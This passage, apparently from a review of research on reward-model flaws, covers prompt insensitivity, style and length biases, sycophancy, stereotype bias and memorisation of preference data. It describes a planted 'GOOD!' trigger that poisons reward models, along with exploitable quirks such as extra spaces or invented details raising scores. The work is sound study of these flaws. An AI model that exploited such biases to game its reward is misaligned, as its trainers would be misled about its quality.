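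Ordinary accuracy also failed to reveal a spurious feature that the researchers planted. They altered 1% of the training pairs by putting "GOOD!" in front of an answer and labelling that answer as preferred. When "GOOD!" was in front of the worse answer, the LLaMA-7B reward models scored that answer higher 85.5% of the time, on average across the datasets. Their accuracy on pairs without "GOOD!" fell only from 75.3% to 74.6%.

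The paper also offers two lightweight remedies that need no contrast examples. ConvexDA swaps words in the training answers for synonyms to make five variants of each example, then trains on one variant that lies at the edge of the group in a two-dimensional map of their meanings. At scoring time, RewardFusion looks up training examples that are nearly identical to the prompt and answer, and averages their scores with the original score.

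Together, the two methods raised response consistency to 57.3% and instruction consistency to 54.1%. Such small gains are unsurprising, because both methods smooth the reward over similar wordings and neither gives the reward model examples of good answers paired with the wrong question.

### From the reward model to the policy

Shen and colleagues trained two policies on Stack Exchange questions to test whether the reward model's error affects the policy. Both started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, but one was trained with the standard reward model and the other with a reward model tuned on contrast examples. On Stack Exchange, this tuning had raised response consistency from 50.1% to 60.9% and ordinary accuracy from 67.3% to 67.9%.

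They compared the policies on MT-Bench, a set of reasoning and instruction-following tasks in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Human raters also judged the policies' answers to 500 unused Stack Exchange questions, where yes counted as 100%, partly or unsure as 50%, and no as 0%.

| Measure | Standard reward model | Contrast-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, one turn | 3.44 | 3.89 |
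| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Usefulness | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factuality | 49.1% | 50.0% |

Relevance didn't change, even though the tuning was about matching answers to questions, because the raters judged relevance by topic and the policies almost always stayed on topic. A language model that can already answer questions rarely writes about something else entirely, so the reward model has few such answers to penalise. To be useful, an answer also had to address the question directly. For example, a reply about additive colours would be on topic but useless to someone who asked about subtractive ones.

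In one published example, a user asked whether "lemonade" is countable and whether one can ask for "a lemonade". The contrast-tuned policy replied that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade. The standard policy replied that the word can't refer to a single glass, then recommended a sentence that used it that way. Shen and colleagues noticed that the standard policy's answers tended to become less useful as they went on. The contrast-tuned policy also had failures, such as answering a long question about learning Salesforce, a business software platform, with little more than a link.

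The experiment suggests that a reward model that makes little use of the question can produce a worse policy, but one pair of policies is weak evidence. Reinforcement learning results can differ noticeably between runs, and each policy here comes from a single run. The improvement in usefulness is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but that test accounts for variation between questions, not between training runs. The contrast-tuned reward model was also trained on extra data, and there was no control trained on the same amount of extra ordinary data.

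The paper is also inconsistent about how the second reward model was made. The main text describes tuning on contrast examples, but an appendix on the training setup lists ConvexDA. If the appendix is right, the two reward models differed by only three points in response consistency on Stack Exchange, and it would be harder to attribute the whole improvement to that difference. The policies were also weak, with MT-Bench scores below 4 out of 10. Judging how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's quality requires larger comparisons, which a later section covers.

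### Mathematical solutions without their questions

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question altogether in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They studied reward models for mathematics, which learn from solutions labeled correct or incorrect rather than from human choices. These models estimate the probability that a solution is right, given the question. Outcome reward models judge a solution as a whole, and process reward models judge it step by step. For the process models, the researchers used the score of the last step.

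Researchers used a reward model to score 32 solutions to each question, then altered the model's input and measured how much each score changed. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different question had a larger effect, and changing the numbers in the question had a larger effect still, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Deleting every step of the solution and leaving only the final answer changed the scores most.

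Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on best-of-n selection, where a model writes n solutions and the reward model picks one. The table gives the share of problems solved when n is 8, averaged over four sets of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the solutions for the first two columns of results, and a much weaker Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote them for the last two.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen, 1.5B process model | Qwen, 7B process model | Llama, 8B outcome model | Llama, 8B process model |
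|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.2% | 66.7% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Full solution, no question | 66.0% | 65.8% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Full solution, wrong question | 65.2% | 64.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 66.2% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Last half of the steps missing | 64.2% | 64.3% | 32.6% | 29.7% |

Selecting solutions with a reward model kept about 60% to 90% of its benefit when the model wasn't given the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly measure whether a solution is coherent, and that earlier work overstated the role of understanding the problem.

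The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. A written solution usually includes the question's numbers and identifies the quantity to be found, so deleting the question removes little information. All the candidates were also attempts at the same question, and many wrong ones presumably contain a slip in algebra or arithmetic that a reader could find without seeing the question. A human marker might also lose little accuracy without it. The question is essential only when a solution is sound but solves a different problem, for example because it rests on a misread condition.

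Giving the reward models a wrong question, however, erased the benefit of selection for three of the four and more than halved it for the fourth. A model that didn't use the question would have picked the same solutions whichever question it was given, so these models do compare the solution with the question when there is one. The experiment doesn't show whether they would detect a subtle misreading of the question, because most of the shuffled questions were quite different problems.

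Deleting steps shows a clearer insensitivity, because the score changes a great deal even though the final answer is as right or wrong as before. This partly reflects the models' training, which may have included few bare answers or solutions that start in the middle. A reward model that could solve the problem itself would rely less on the steps.

### Whether newer reward models use the prompt

Newer reward models look better in tests on ordinary chat prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. Each model scored answers from HelpSteer2, a collection with human ratings, once with their own prompt and once with each of four random prompts from the collection. The answer's own prompt gave the highest score between 88% and 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Swapping in a random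 prompt lowered the score by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations.

Two checks support this result. When the researchers replaced the answers with one stock reply thanking the user for the question, the original prompt scored highest about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The effect therefore comes from how well the prompt matches the answer, not from some prompts getting higher scores regardless of the answer. When they reworded the prompts without changing the task, this accounted for at most 5% of the variance in scores.

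In the earlier formula, m(x, y) has become large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that having the right prompt affected the score 4 to 18 times as much as which answer was scored. Larger open models identified the right prompt just as well. Three reward models with 27 to 72 billion parameters did so 97% to 99% of the time on HelpSteer, an older collection with four rated answers per prompt.

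The prompt also affected how these reward models ranked answers. On HelpSteer, the six smaller models scored an answer 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher when its helpfulness rating was one standard deviation above that of another answer to the same prompt. When one generic instruction replaced every prompt, this figure fell to between −0.19 and 0.21, and three of the six models no longer favoured the more helpful answers. The drop was smaller on HelpSteer2, where all six still favoured them.

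This differs sharply from the result in mathematics, where reward models could mostly judge answers without the question. This is probably because chat answers reveal less about what the user wanted. A reader can check a calculation without seeing the problem, but can't tell whether a chat reply is good without knowing what the user asked for.

How a reward model is trained also affects how much it uses the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open language models, on 6,667 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2. When they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on which answer in each pair was preferred, using the Bradley–Terry method, substituting a random prompt lowered the score by about 2.0 standard deviations. Training on numerical ratings of the same answers increased the drop to about 2.8. Neither version was trained on answers paired with the wrong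 prompts, so the ability to detect such mismatches probably came from pretraining. Ratings may bring out more of this ability because they show how good each answer was, not just which of two was better.

But a random prompt is a much easier test than the one Shen and colleagues used, since it usually concerns a different subject. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried closer substitutes. When the new prompt was a sub-question of the original, the six models scored the answer higher with the original prompt only 69% to 79% of the time. Each comparison seems to involve one substitute, which would make chance 50%. Part of this decline is reasonable, because a full answer also answers the sub-question, though it says more than the user needs. Even so, the reward models often failed to give the answer a higher score with the prompt it suited better.

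Some developers use language models as judges instead of reward models that output a single number. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open language models to rate HelpSteer answers from 1 to 5. Answers were rated higher with their own prompt than with four random ones 86% of the time by Llama-3.1-8B, 94% by Qwen3-8B and 96% by Llama-3.1-70B, so these judges were no better than the reward models at matching answers to prompts. The judges gave their ratings immediately, so these figures don't show whether a judge makes more use of the prompt when it writes out its reasons first.

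Greater sensitivity to the prompt doesn't make a reward model better overall. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used nine scorers to select the best answers from HelpSteer, the one that most penalised answers paired with the wrong prompt did not select the most helpful set.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) cites the 2023 results as evidence that reward models are insensitive to features that cause human preference. From its own experiments, mainly on a 1-billion-parameter model, the paper concludes that reward models trained on preference pairs can't yet judge quality where it depends on context. This is compatible with the high scores on random prompts, because noticing that an answer belongs to another conversation is a different task from judging which of several sensible answers suits a particular user.

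*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark for this harder task. It starts with four different answers to one request. For each answer, a language model rewrites the request to include a situation, purpose or type of user that makes that answer the only logical fit. The new prompt must not name the stylistic traits it calls for, so the reward model has to infer them. A language model then grades the prompts for clarity and for how strongly they favour the intended answer. All four answers are on topic, and each is right for one prompt. A reward model that scored answers on general appeal would therefore choose the same one every time and be right on only one prompt in four.

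## Comparing what moves people with what moves the score

Swapping the question tests whether a reward model responds to how well the answer fits the question. To test features of the answer itself, such as politeness or specificity, researchers have to change the answer. Comparing the average scores of existing answers with and without a feature mixes its effect with the effects of other differences between the two groups. If the rude answers in a collection also contain more typos, they could score much lower on average even if rudeness has no effect on the reward model's scores.

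Counterfactual answers avoid this problem, and a language model can write thousands of them cheaply, but its rewrites often change other features too.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for these side effects in *RATE* by rewriting each answer twice. They instruct GPT-4o to remove the feature from an answer that has it, changing nothing else, and then to put it back. They compare the scores of the two rewrites and leave out the original. If GPT-4o corrects typos whatever the instruction, neither rewrite contains any, so the correction doesn't affect the comparison.

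Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of answer y that has the feature, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. The estimated effect of the feature on the score is then:

- if y has the feature, r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks the feature, r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over all answers estimates the reward model's average sensitivity to the feature. The average over only the answers that have the feature, or only those that lack it, can be different. For example, making helpful answers unhelpful may lower the score more than making unhelpful answers helpful raises it.

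One of the paper's tests shows how the correction works. Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter should hardly matter to a reward model, so the true effect of starting with a vowel is close to zero. These are the scores of two of the reviews:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
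| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals gives an effect of −2.4, which would suggest that the reward model penalizes vowels. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for one review and 0 for the other, an average of −1.0. Comparing each review's two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05.

On the full dataset, the first two estimates also moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the simple comparison of averages rose, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite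 estimate barely changed.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must be the same whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and they must add to the score separately from the feature. The first assumption can fail, as in one of the paper's examples, where a rewrite for negative sentiment changed "is able to" to "is unable to" in a claim about what a criminal justice degree can do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. Rewriting twice can't cancel this change in meaning because it occurs only in the negative version, so the estimated effect of sentiment may include an effect of accuracy.

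On leading open reward models of 2024, comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards length may come from how people measured it. The helpfulness result is more relevant to the causes of preference that reward models miss, because a model can appear to respond strongly to helpfulness when it is partly responding to other features of helpful answers.

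### People's choices on the same pairs

RATE measures what moves the score. Finding out whether the score misses something people care about also requires people's choices between the same answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected both scores and choices for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

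For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used RATE's double rewriting to produce one answer with more of the feature and one with less. The questions for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The questions for vagueness were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair. Online workers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because it required expert knowledge.

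Bharadwaj and colleagues then scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They generally gave higher scores to answers with more of a feature (average correlation +0.36), while people were slightly less likely to prefer those answers (−0.12).

The gap between reward models and people varied widely by feature, which the averages don't show. Reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. Reward models chose the answer with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. But people liked structured answers about as much as reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. Reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people, who were about evenly split. Chatbots acting as judges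 chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

A conflict rate of 39.4% overstates the reward models' errors, because a majority of three people is a noisy standard. The paper's agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on 57% of the vagueness pairs, 42% for structure, 32% for jargon, 22% for sycophancy and 16% for length. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time, though the option to declare a tie makes unanimous votes rarer. So for length and sycophancy, the majority vote on a single pair is weak evidence of what most people would choose. Totals across many pairs are more reliable. The majority chose the longer answer in only about 30 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority, which is unlikely to be chance.

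For the other three features, a rough calculation shows how often even a perfect reward model would conflict with the majority. Suppose that on every pair each judge picks the more popular answer with the same probability p. The chance that all three judges agree is then p³ + (1 − p)³. For jargon, the judges were unanimous on 32% of pairs, which implies that p is about 0.65 and that a majority of three would favour the less popular answer 28% of the time. The corresponding figures are 17% for structure and 8% for vagueness, and all three rise if some pairs are clearer than others. Conflicts over structure are therefore no more frequent than noise alone would produce, but conflicts over jargon and vagueness, at more than 50% each, are well above that level.

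The reward models' scores seem to have been a poor guide to when people would welcome jargon. If the models' choices were unrelated to people's, the two would conflict on about 48% of pairs, and the actual rate was close to that. However, GPT-4o was told to write the jargon for a technically proficient audience, and the judges were ordinary online workers. Specialists might have chosen differently.

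Vagueness looks most like a cause of human preferences that reward models miss. People preferred specific claims, but the reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time. However, the judges were authors who knew what the study was testing, and the rewrites changed more than vagueness. In the paper's example, the vague answer puts its claims under labelled headings, while the specific one is in ordinary prose. The vague answer may have scored higher partly because of its structure, since the reward models gave the more structured answer a higher score in about 90% of the structure pairs. Rewriting twice doesn't remove the effect of structure if only the vague version gets headings.

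The illustration for length has a similar problem. The longer answer about exercise recommends at least 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day, which the shorter one doesn't mention. It also replaces plain words with technical ones. Differences other than length could therefore lead a person or a reward model to choose either answer.

### Reward models that contradict their training labels

Regression can separate features without rewriting any text. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) applies it to Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contains 160,800 preference pairs. It compares a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, before and after training on these pairs.

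GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue for 19 features. Two were "target" features that the training was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features that the reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues then fitted this equation:

score = constant for the pair + sum of (weight of each feature × 1 if the dialogue has it, 0 if not) + error

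The constant absorbs whatever the two dialogues in a pair have in common, including the prompt. Each weight estimates how many points a feature adds when the other listed features stay the same. Training raised the weight of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model became much more sensitive to harmlessness, a cause it had been missing, but still rewarded eloquence. Omitted-variable bias may still inflate the weight of eloquence, because the listed features don't cover everything that accompanies it.

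Revel and colleagues also measured "alignment resistance", the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the answer that the person rejected higher. This share was 26% even after the reward model had been trained on these same pairs. The table breaks the pairs down by whether the reward model agreed with the human label before and after training.

| Reward model and human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
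|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed before, agreed after | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed before, disagreed after | 8% | 47% |

The last column suggests that many of these conflicts come from doubtful labels. Where the reward model's preferences conflicted with people's both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo's usually did too. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of all pairs, and the researchers also found many of them hard to tell apart. A 74% match with individual labels is also about the rate at which InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another. But the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo could both misjudge helpfulness in the same way, in which case their agreement would not show that the labels were wrong.

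In a final test, a language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features examined, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. It raised the odds of a correct ranking becoming wrong by about 12% to 13%.

### Correct content against attractive style

Disagreement between people matters less when one answer contains a clear error. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of this kind. In one example, the answers explain Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct answer scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then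 raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

The benchmark has 1,327 items covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and wrong answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's writing. Older benchmarks often took the good answer from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model. People checked the facts in the chat answers, and programs checked the mathematics and code. In the safety items, the wrong answer is either a harmful reply or a needless refusal.

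Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. Matching every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per item, which the benchmark divides into three groups:

- In the easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- In the normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.
- In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

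Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. One of the best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right 70.1% of the time overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons. A much larger model, with 340 billion parameters, scored 69.5% overall.

As in the tests that swapped questions, a reward model can score near 50% without ignoring the cause. A reward model that responded only to elaborate style would score near zero on the hard comparisons, so correctness outweighed style in a little under half of them. This is still a serious weakness, because making an answer longer and better formatted is usually easier for a policy than making it correct.

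RM-Bench measures how often reward models prefer the factually correct answer, which may not be the one people prefer. Someone without a background in physics might also choose the longer, wrong explanation of Schrödinger's cat, so some of the errors may come from the training labels. To find out, researchers would need human choices on the same pairs, ideally from people who had time to check the facts.

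### Biases in newer reward models

By 2026, developers were training reward models on data selected to reduce known biases, especially the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited four such models and an older one from OpenAssistant. To test for length bias, they had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to nearly 480. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong one of about 180 words.

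The older model was biased towards length. It performed at chance when the solutions were of similar length but did much better when the correct one was long. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, so they were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was wordy. Few readers would accept a wrong answer to avoid padding, though they may reasonably dislike padding in a simple calculation.

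Sycophancy decreased but did not disappear. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues selected questions where it scored the right answer above the alternatives. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user to each question. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
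| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The newer models distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones far better than the older model does, but the best of them still accepted about one wrong suggestion in four. These failures probably don't reflect a lack of knowledge, because each model had ranked the right answer first when there was no suggestion. The user's opinion often affected the score more than correctness did.

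All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Wrong answers scored higher when direct than when hedged, the opposite of what a developer would want. Fein and colleagues decided for themselves which answers should score higher and didn't ask people to judge the pairs, so the reward models may reflect a human preference for confident answers.

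The audit also found smaller effects. The position of the correct answer in a list of options changed every reward model's accuracy by between 2% and 28%. Scores also correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4.

Reward models are also uneven in how they score social stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 16 dedicated reward models and the implicit rewards of 11 policies on short passages that could continue with either a stereotype or its opposite. On race, the seven dedicated models that clearly favoured the opposite of the stereotype were also the seven highest-ranked on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Higher-ranked models also avoided religious stereotypes more often. But 12 of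 the 16 dedicated models clearly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none clearly favoured the opposite in either category.

Biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall score. One Skywork model chose the stereotype in about 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral. By category, it chose the stereotype 64% of the time for gender and 58% for occupation, but only 43% for race and 40% for religion.

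The improvement on race and religion may have little to do with better reward modelling. It is mostly a difference between families of base models, and the correlation with benchmark rank disappears within families. *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining* likewise found that the value preferences of ten open reward models varied with the base model. Those built on Llama, for example, consistently favoured "agency", one of two broad dimensions that psychologists use to describe values.

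Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that results can depend heavily on the wording of the test prompts. One reward model, InternLM2-7B, scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one 56% of the time, so it seemed to avoid stereotypes at the expense of relevance. When the prompt was an explicit request for a continuation, the figure fell to about 13%. On a set of everyday moral judgements, a clearer prompt raised another model's accuracy from 39% to 99.6%. When a reward model seems insensitive to some quality of an answer, the cause may therefore be only an unclear prompt.

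### Searching for biases without a list

The audits above test features that researchers already suspected. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to look for new ones in Skywork-V2-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above), which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.

The search starts with a set of similar user prompts. Several language models answer them, the reward model scores the answers, and another language model proposes features that seem common among high-scoring ones. To test each feature, a language model rewrites answers once with the feature and once without it. Both answers in a pair are rewrites, so some side effects of rewriting cancel, as they do in RATE. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's score on average but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answer without it in more than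 half of the comparisons. The search keeps the most promising features, generates variations on them, and tests those in the same way.

This can lead to features a researcher would be unlikely to think of. In one run, on questions about politics, the first proposal was that minor typos raise an answer's score, but they lowered it. A later variation, extra spaces between words, raised the score by 0.91 points, although the judge chose the spaced-out answer only 22% of the time. Three spaces between every word raised the score by 0.41, and the judge chose those answers 3% of the time. The effect appeared for many but not all kinds of conversational prompt.

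Another run used questions about plausible events that never happened. The search produced the hypothesis that the reward model favoured quotations attributed to a named official with no citation. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general preference and tested it by adding invented details about the event. These raised the score by an average of 2.5 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93%. The judge chose the answers with invented details only 16% of the time. A reward model can hardly verify every claim in an answer, so it may treat detail as a sign of knowledge, as people may when they can't check the claims.

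The same feature can also affect the score differently depending on the prompt. Of seven formatting features, only bold text raised the score on a broad mixture of prompts. On requests for how-to guides, lists raised it too. That may be right, since people often want steps in a list.

The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates for a final test on new prompts. Ten passed a strict statistical threshold for both the reward model and the judge. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a related search on an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious language.

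The main limitation of Wang and colleagues' search is that it uses a language model's judgments in place of people's. They expect the choice of judge to matter little because the biases they found are plainly undesirable, and they inspected the results and removed any that did not seem so. This inspection guards against false alarms, but the search can still miss biases because it discards any feature that the judge also favours. Sycophancy could be such a feature, since the chatbot judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured it far more than people did.

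## What reward models memorise from preference data

A reward model can fit a preference pair by learning a rule that also ranks other pairs correctly, or by memorising something specific to that pair. Memorising isn't always a fault, since even good rules have exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues studied which pairs reward models memorise and which rules they fall back on for new pairs. Their results help explain how training on human choices can produce the biases described above.

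### Measuring memorisation

Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, began in research on classifiers. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended it to language models. It compares how well models do on an example when they trained on it with how well they do when they didn't. For a preference pair:

memorisation = average probability of the person's choice, with the pair in the training data − average probability of the person's choice, without it

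The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Suppose a person asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and prefers the reply "Yes" to a long history of the city. Reward models trained on this pair score "Yes" 2.4 points higher than the history, which gives a probability of 0.92 that "Yes" is preferred. Reward models trained without the pair score "Yes" 0.4 points lower, which gives a probability of 0.40. The memorisation is the difference between these probabilities, 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52.

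A pair with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.94 has a memorisation of only 0.03, and so does a pair with 0.33 and 0.30. The first pair follows a rule that the models learned from other data, while the models got the second wrong either way. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analyse the two averages as well as their difference.

### The experiment

The researchers used two public datasets. For PRISM, about 1,400 people in 38 countries talked to chatbots, often about contested topics, and rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. For Community Alignment, one language model wrote four deliberately varied answers each time, and the person picked the best. From this second dataset, the researchers used the English conversations of about 770 people in India and the United States. This gave 57,900 pairs of answers from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment.

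For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and left each person's pairs out of the training data for five of them. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 300 had not seen any given document. With only five models for comparison, the reward-model results are more reliable for broad kinds of pairs than for individual ones. Because whole people were left out, a reward model may also do badly on a pair because the person's tastes are unfamiliar. The researchers consider this a minor problem, because memorisation varied much more within one person's pairs than between people.

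The researchers trained the reward models for three passes over the data, although the models did best on new pairs after one. The extra passes lowered accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Stopping after one pass would probably reduce memorisation. But the researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters, which usually leads to less memorisation than training the whole model.

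To find out what memorised pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled every answer for 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and compliance with the request. They added the datasets' own information about the people, their ratings and the models that wrote the answers. They then used a small neural network to predict the memorisation results from these features, and Shapley values, a method from game theory, to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The table shows the average size of the contribution from each group of features.

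| Feature group | PRISM, trained on | PRISM, held out | PRISM, memorisation | Community, trained on | Community, held out | Community, memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | same model | same model | same model |
| Strength of human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
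| Compliance and related behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Person's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. These are associations, and the researchers say that establishing causes would require changing the reward models' internal representations.

The researchers repeated the PRISM analysis with a 3-billion-parameter model, using eight training runs and two held-out runs per pair. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on new pairs, but the same features mattered. This doesn't show what happens in much larger reward models.

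### Memory spent on clear preferences

Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a reward model would ideally learn general rules for obvious pairs and memorise difficult ones. They conclude from results on PRISM that reward models instead waste memory on easy pairs. The models did steadily better on training pairs as the gap between a person's ratings of the two responses grew, but the gap made little difference on held-out pairs, except at the extremes.

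However, a large gap in ratings shows that the person found the choice easy. Reward models' performance on held-out pairs didn't rise with the gap, which suggests that they didn't find these pairs easy too. Zhang and colleagues found that language models memorised documents of intermediate difficulty most, because easy ones needed no memorising and the models couldn't learn the hardest. It may be reasonable for a reward model to memorise pairs that people find clear but it can't predict.

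The experiment's design may also have contributed to the pattern. The loss for PRISM followed Meta's Llama 2 in requiring a wider lead in score when the person's ratings were further apart. When the lead is 3 points, requiring one extra point makes the loss push about 2.5 times as hard to widen it. Community Alignment has no ratings, so the researchers estimated the strength of preference from how much people agreed about the same answers. A reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is judging, so it can't fit everyone's labels when people disagree, however much it memorises.

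Even without these complications, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can fall when a reward model widens the score gap on pairs it already ranks correctly. Suppose a reward model uses only length, and people preferred the longer answer in 90 of 100 pairs. The table shows the total loss when the longer answer scores 1 point higher and when it scores 2 points higher.

| Lead of the longer answer | Loss on 90 pairs, longer preferred | Loss on 10 pairs, shorter preferred | Total loss |
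|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 28.2 | 13.1 | 41.3 |
| 2 points | 11.4 | 21.3 | 32.7 |

Doubling the lead cuts the total loss by about a fifth, even though it corrects no rankings and makes the ten errors worse. The ten misranked pairs then account for about two thirds of the remaining loss. If the model can't find the real cause of people's choices, it can still reduce this loss by memorising them.

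For any single pair, the loss does push harder when the ranking is wrong. But Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, found that the resulting change to the model also depends on how different the two answers look to it. The last layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the answer. The size of the update to those weights is:

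(1 − σ(lead of the preferred answer)) × distance between the two representations

Suppose a reward model wrongly ranks two solutions that differ by one step, with a lead of −1 and a distance of 1. The update is 0.73. A pair with a lead of 1 and a distance of 5 gives an update of 1.34, so it changes the weights almost twice as much even though the model already ranks it correctly. For the rest of the network, the formula gives only an upper limit on the update, under a smoothness assumption.

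This could make a reward model insensitive to small but decisive errors. On RewardBench, pairs that tested reasoning had the most similar representations and produced the weakest updates. Xie and colleagues gave similar pairs more weight in training and dissimilar pairs less. The change in weighting raised accuracy on reasoning by 3 to 8 percentage points across two base models and two datasets.

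The gain was smaller on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer correct content over attractive style. Accuracy on its hard comparisons rose only from 29.5% to 32.5%. The experiment also doesn't confirm that reward models waste memory on pairs with a wide gap in ratings, because distance between representations is not the same as strength of preference.

### Traces of how the data were collected

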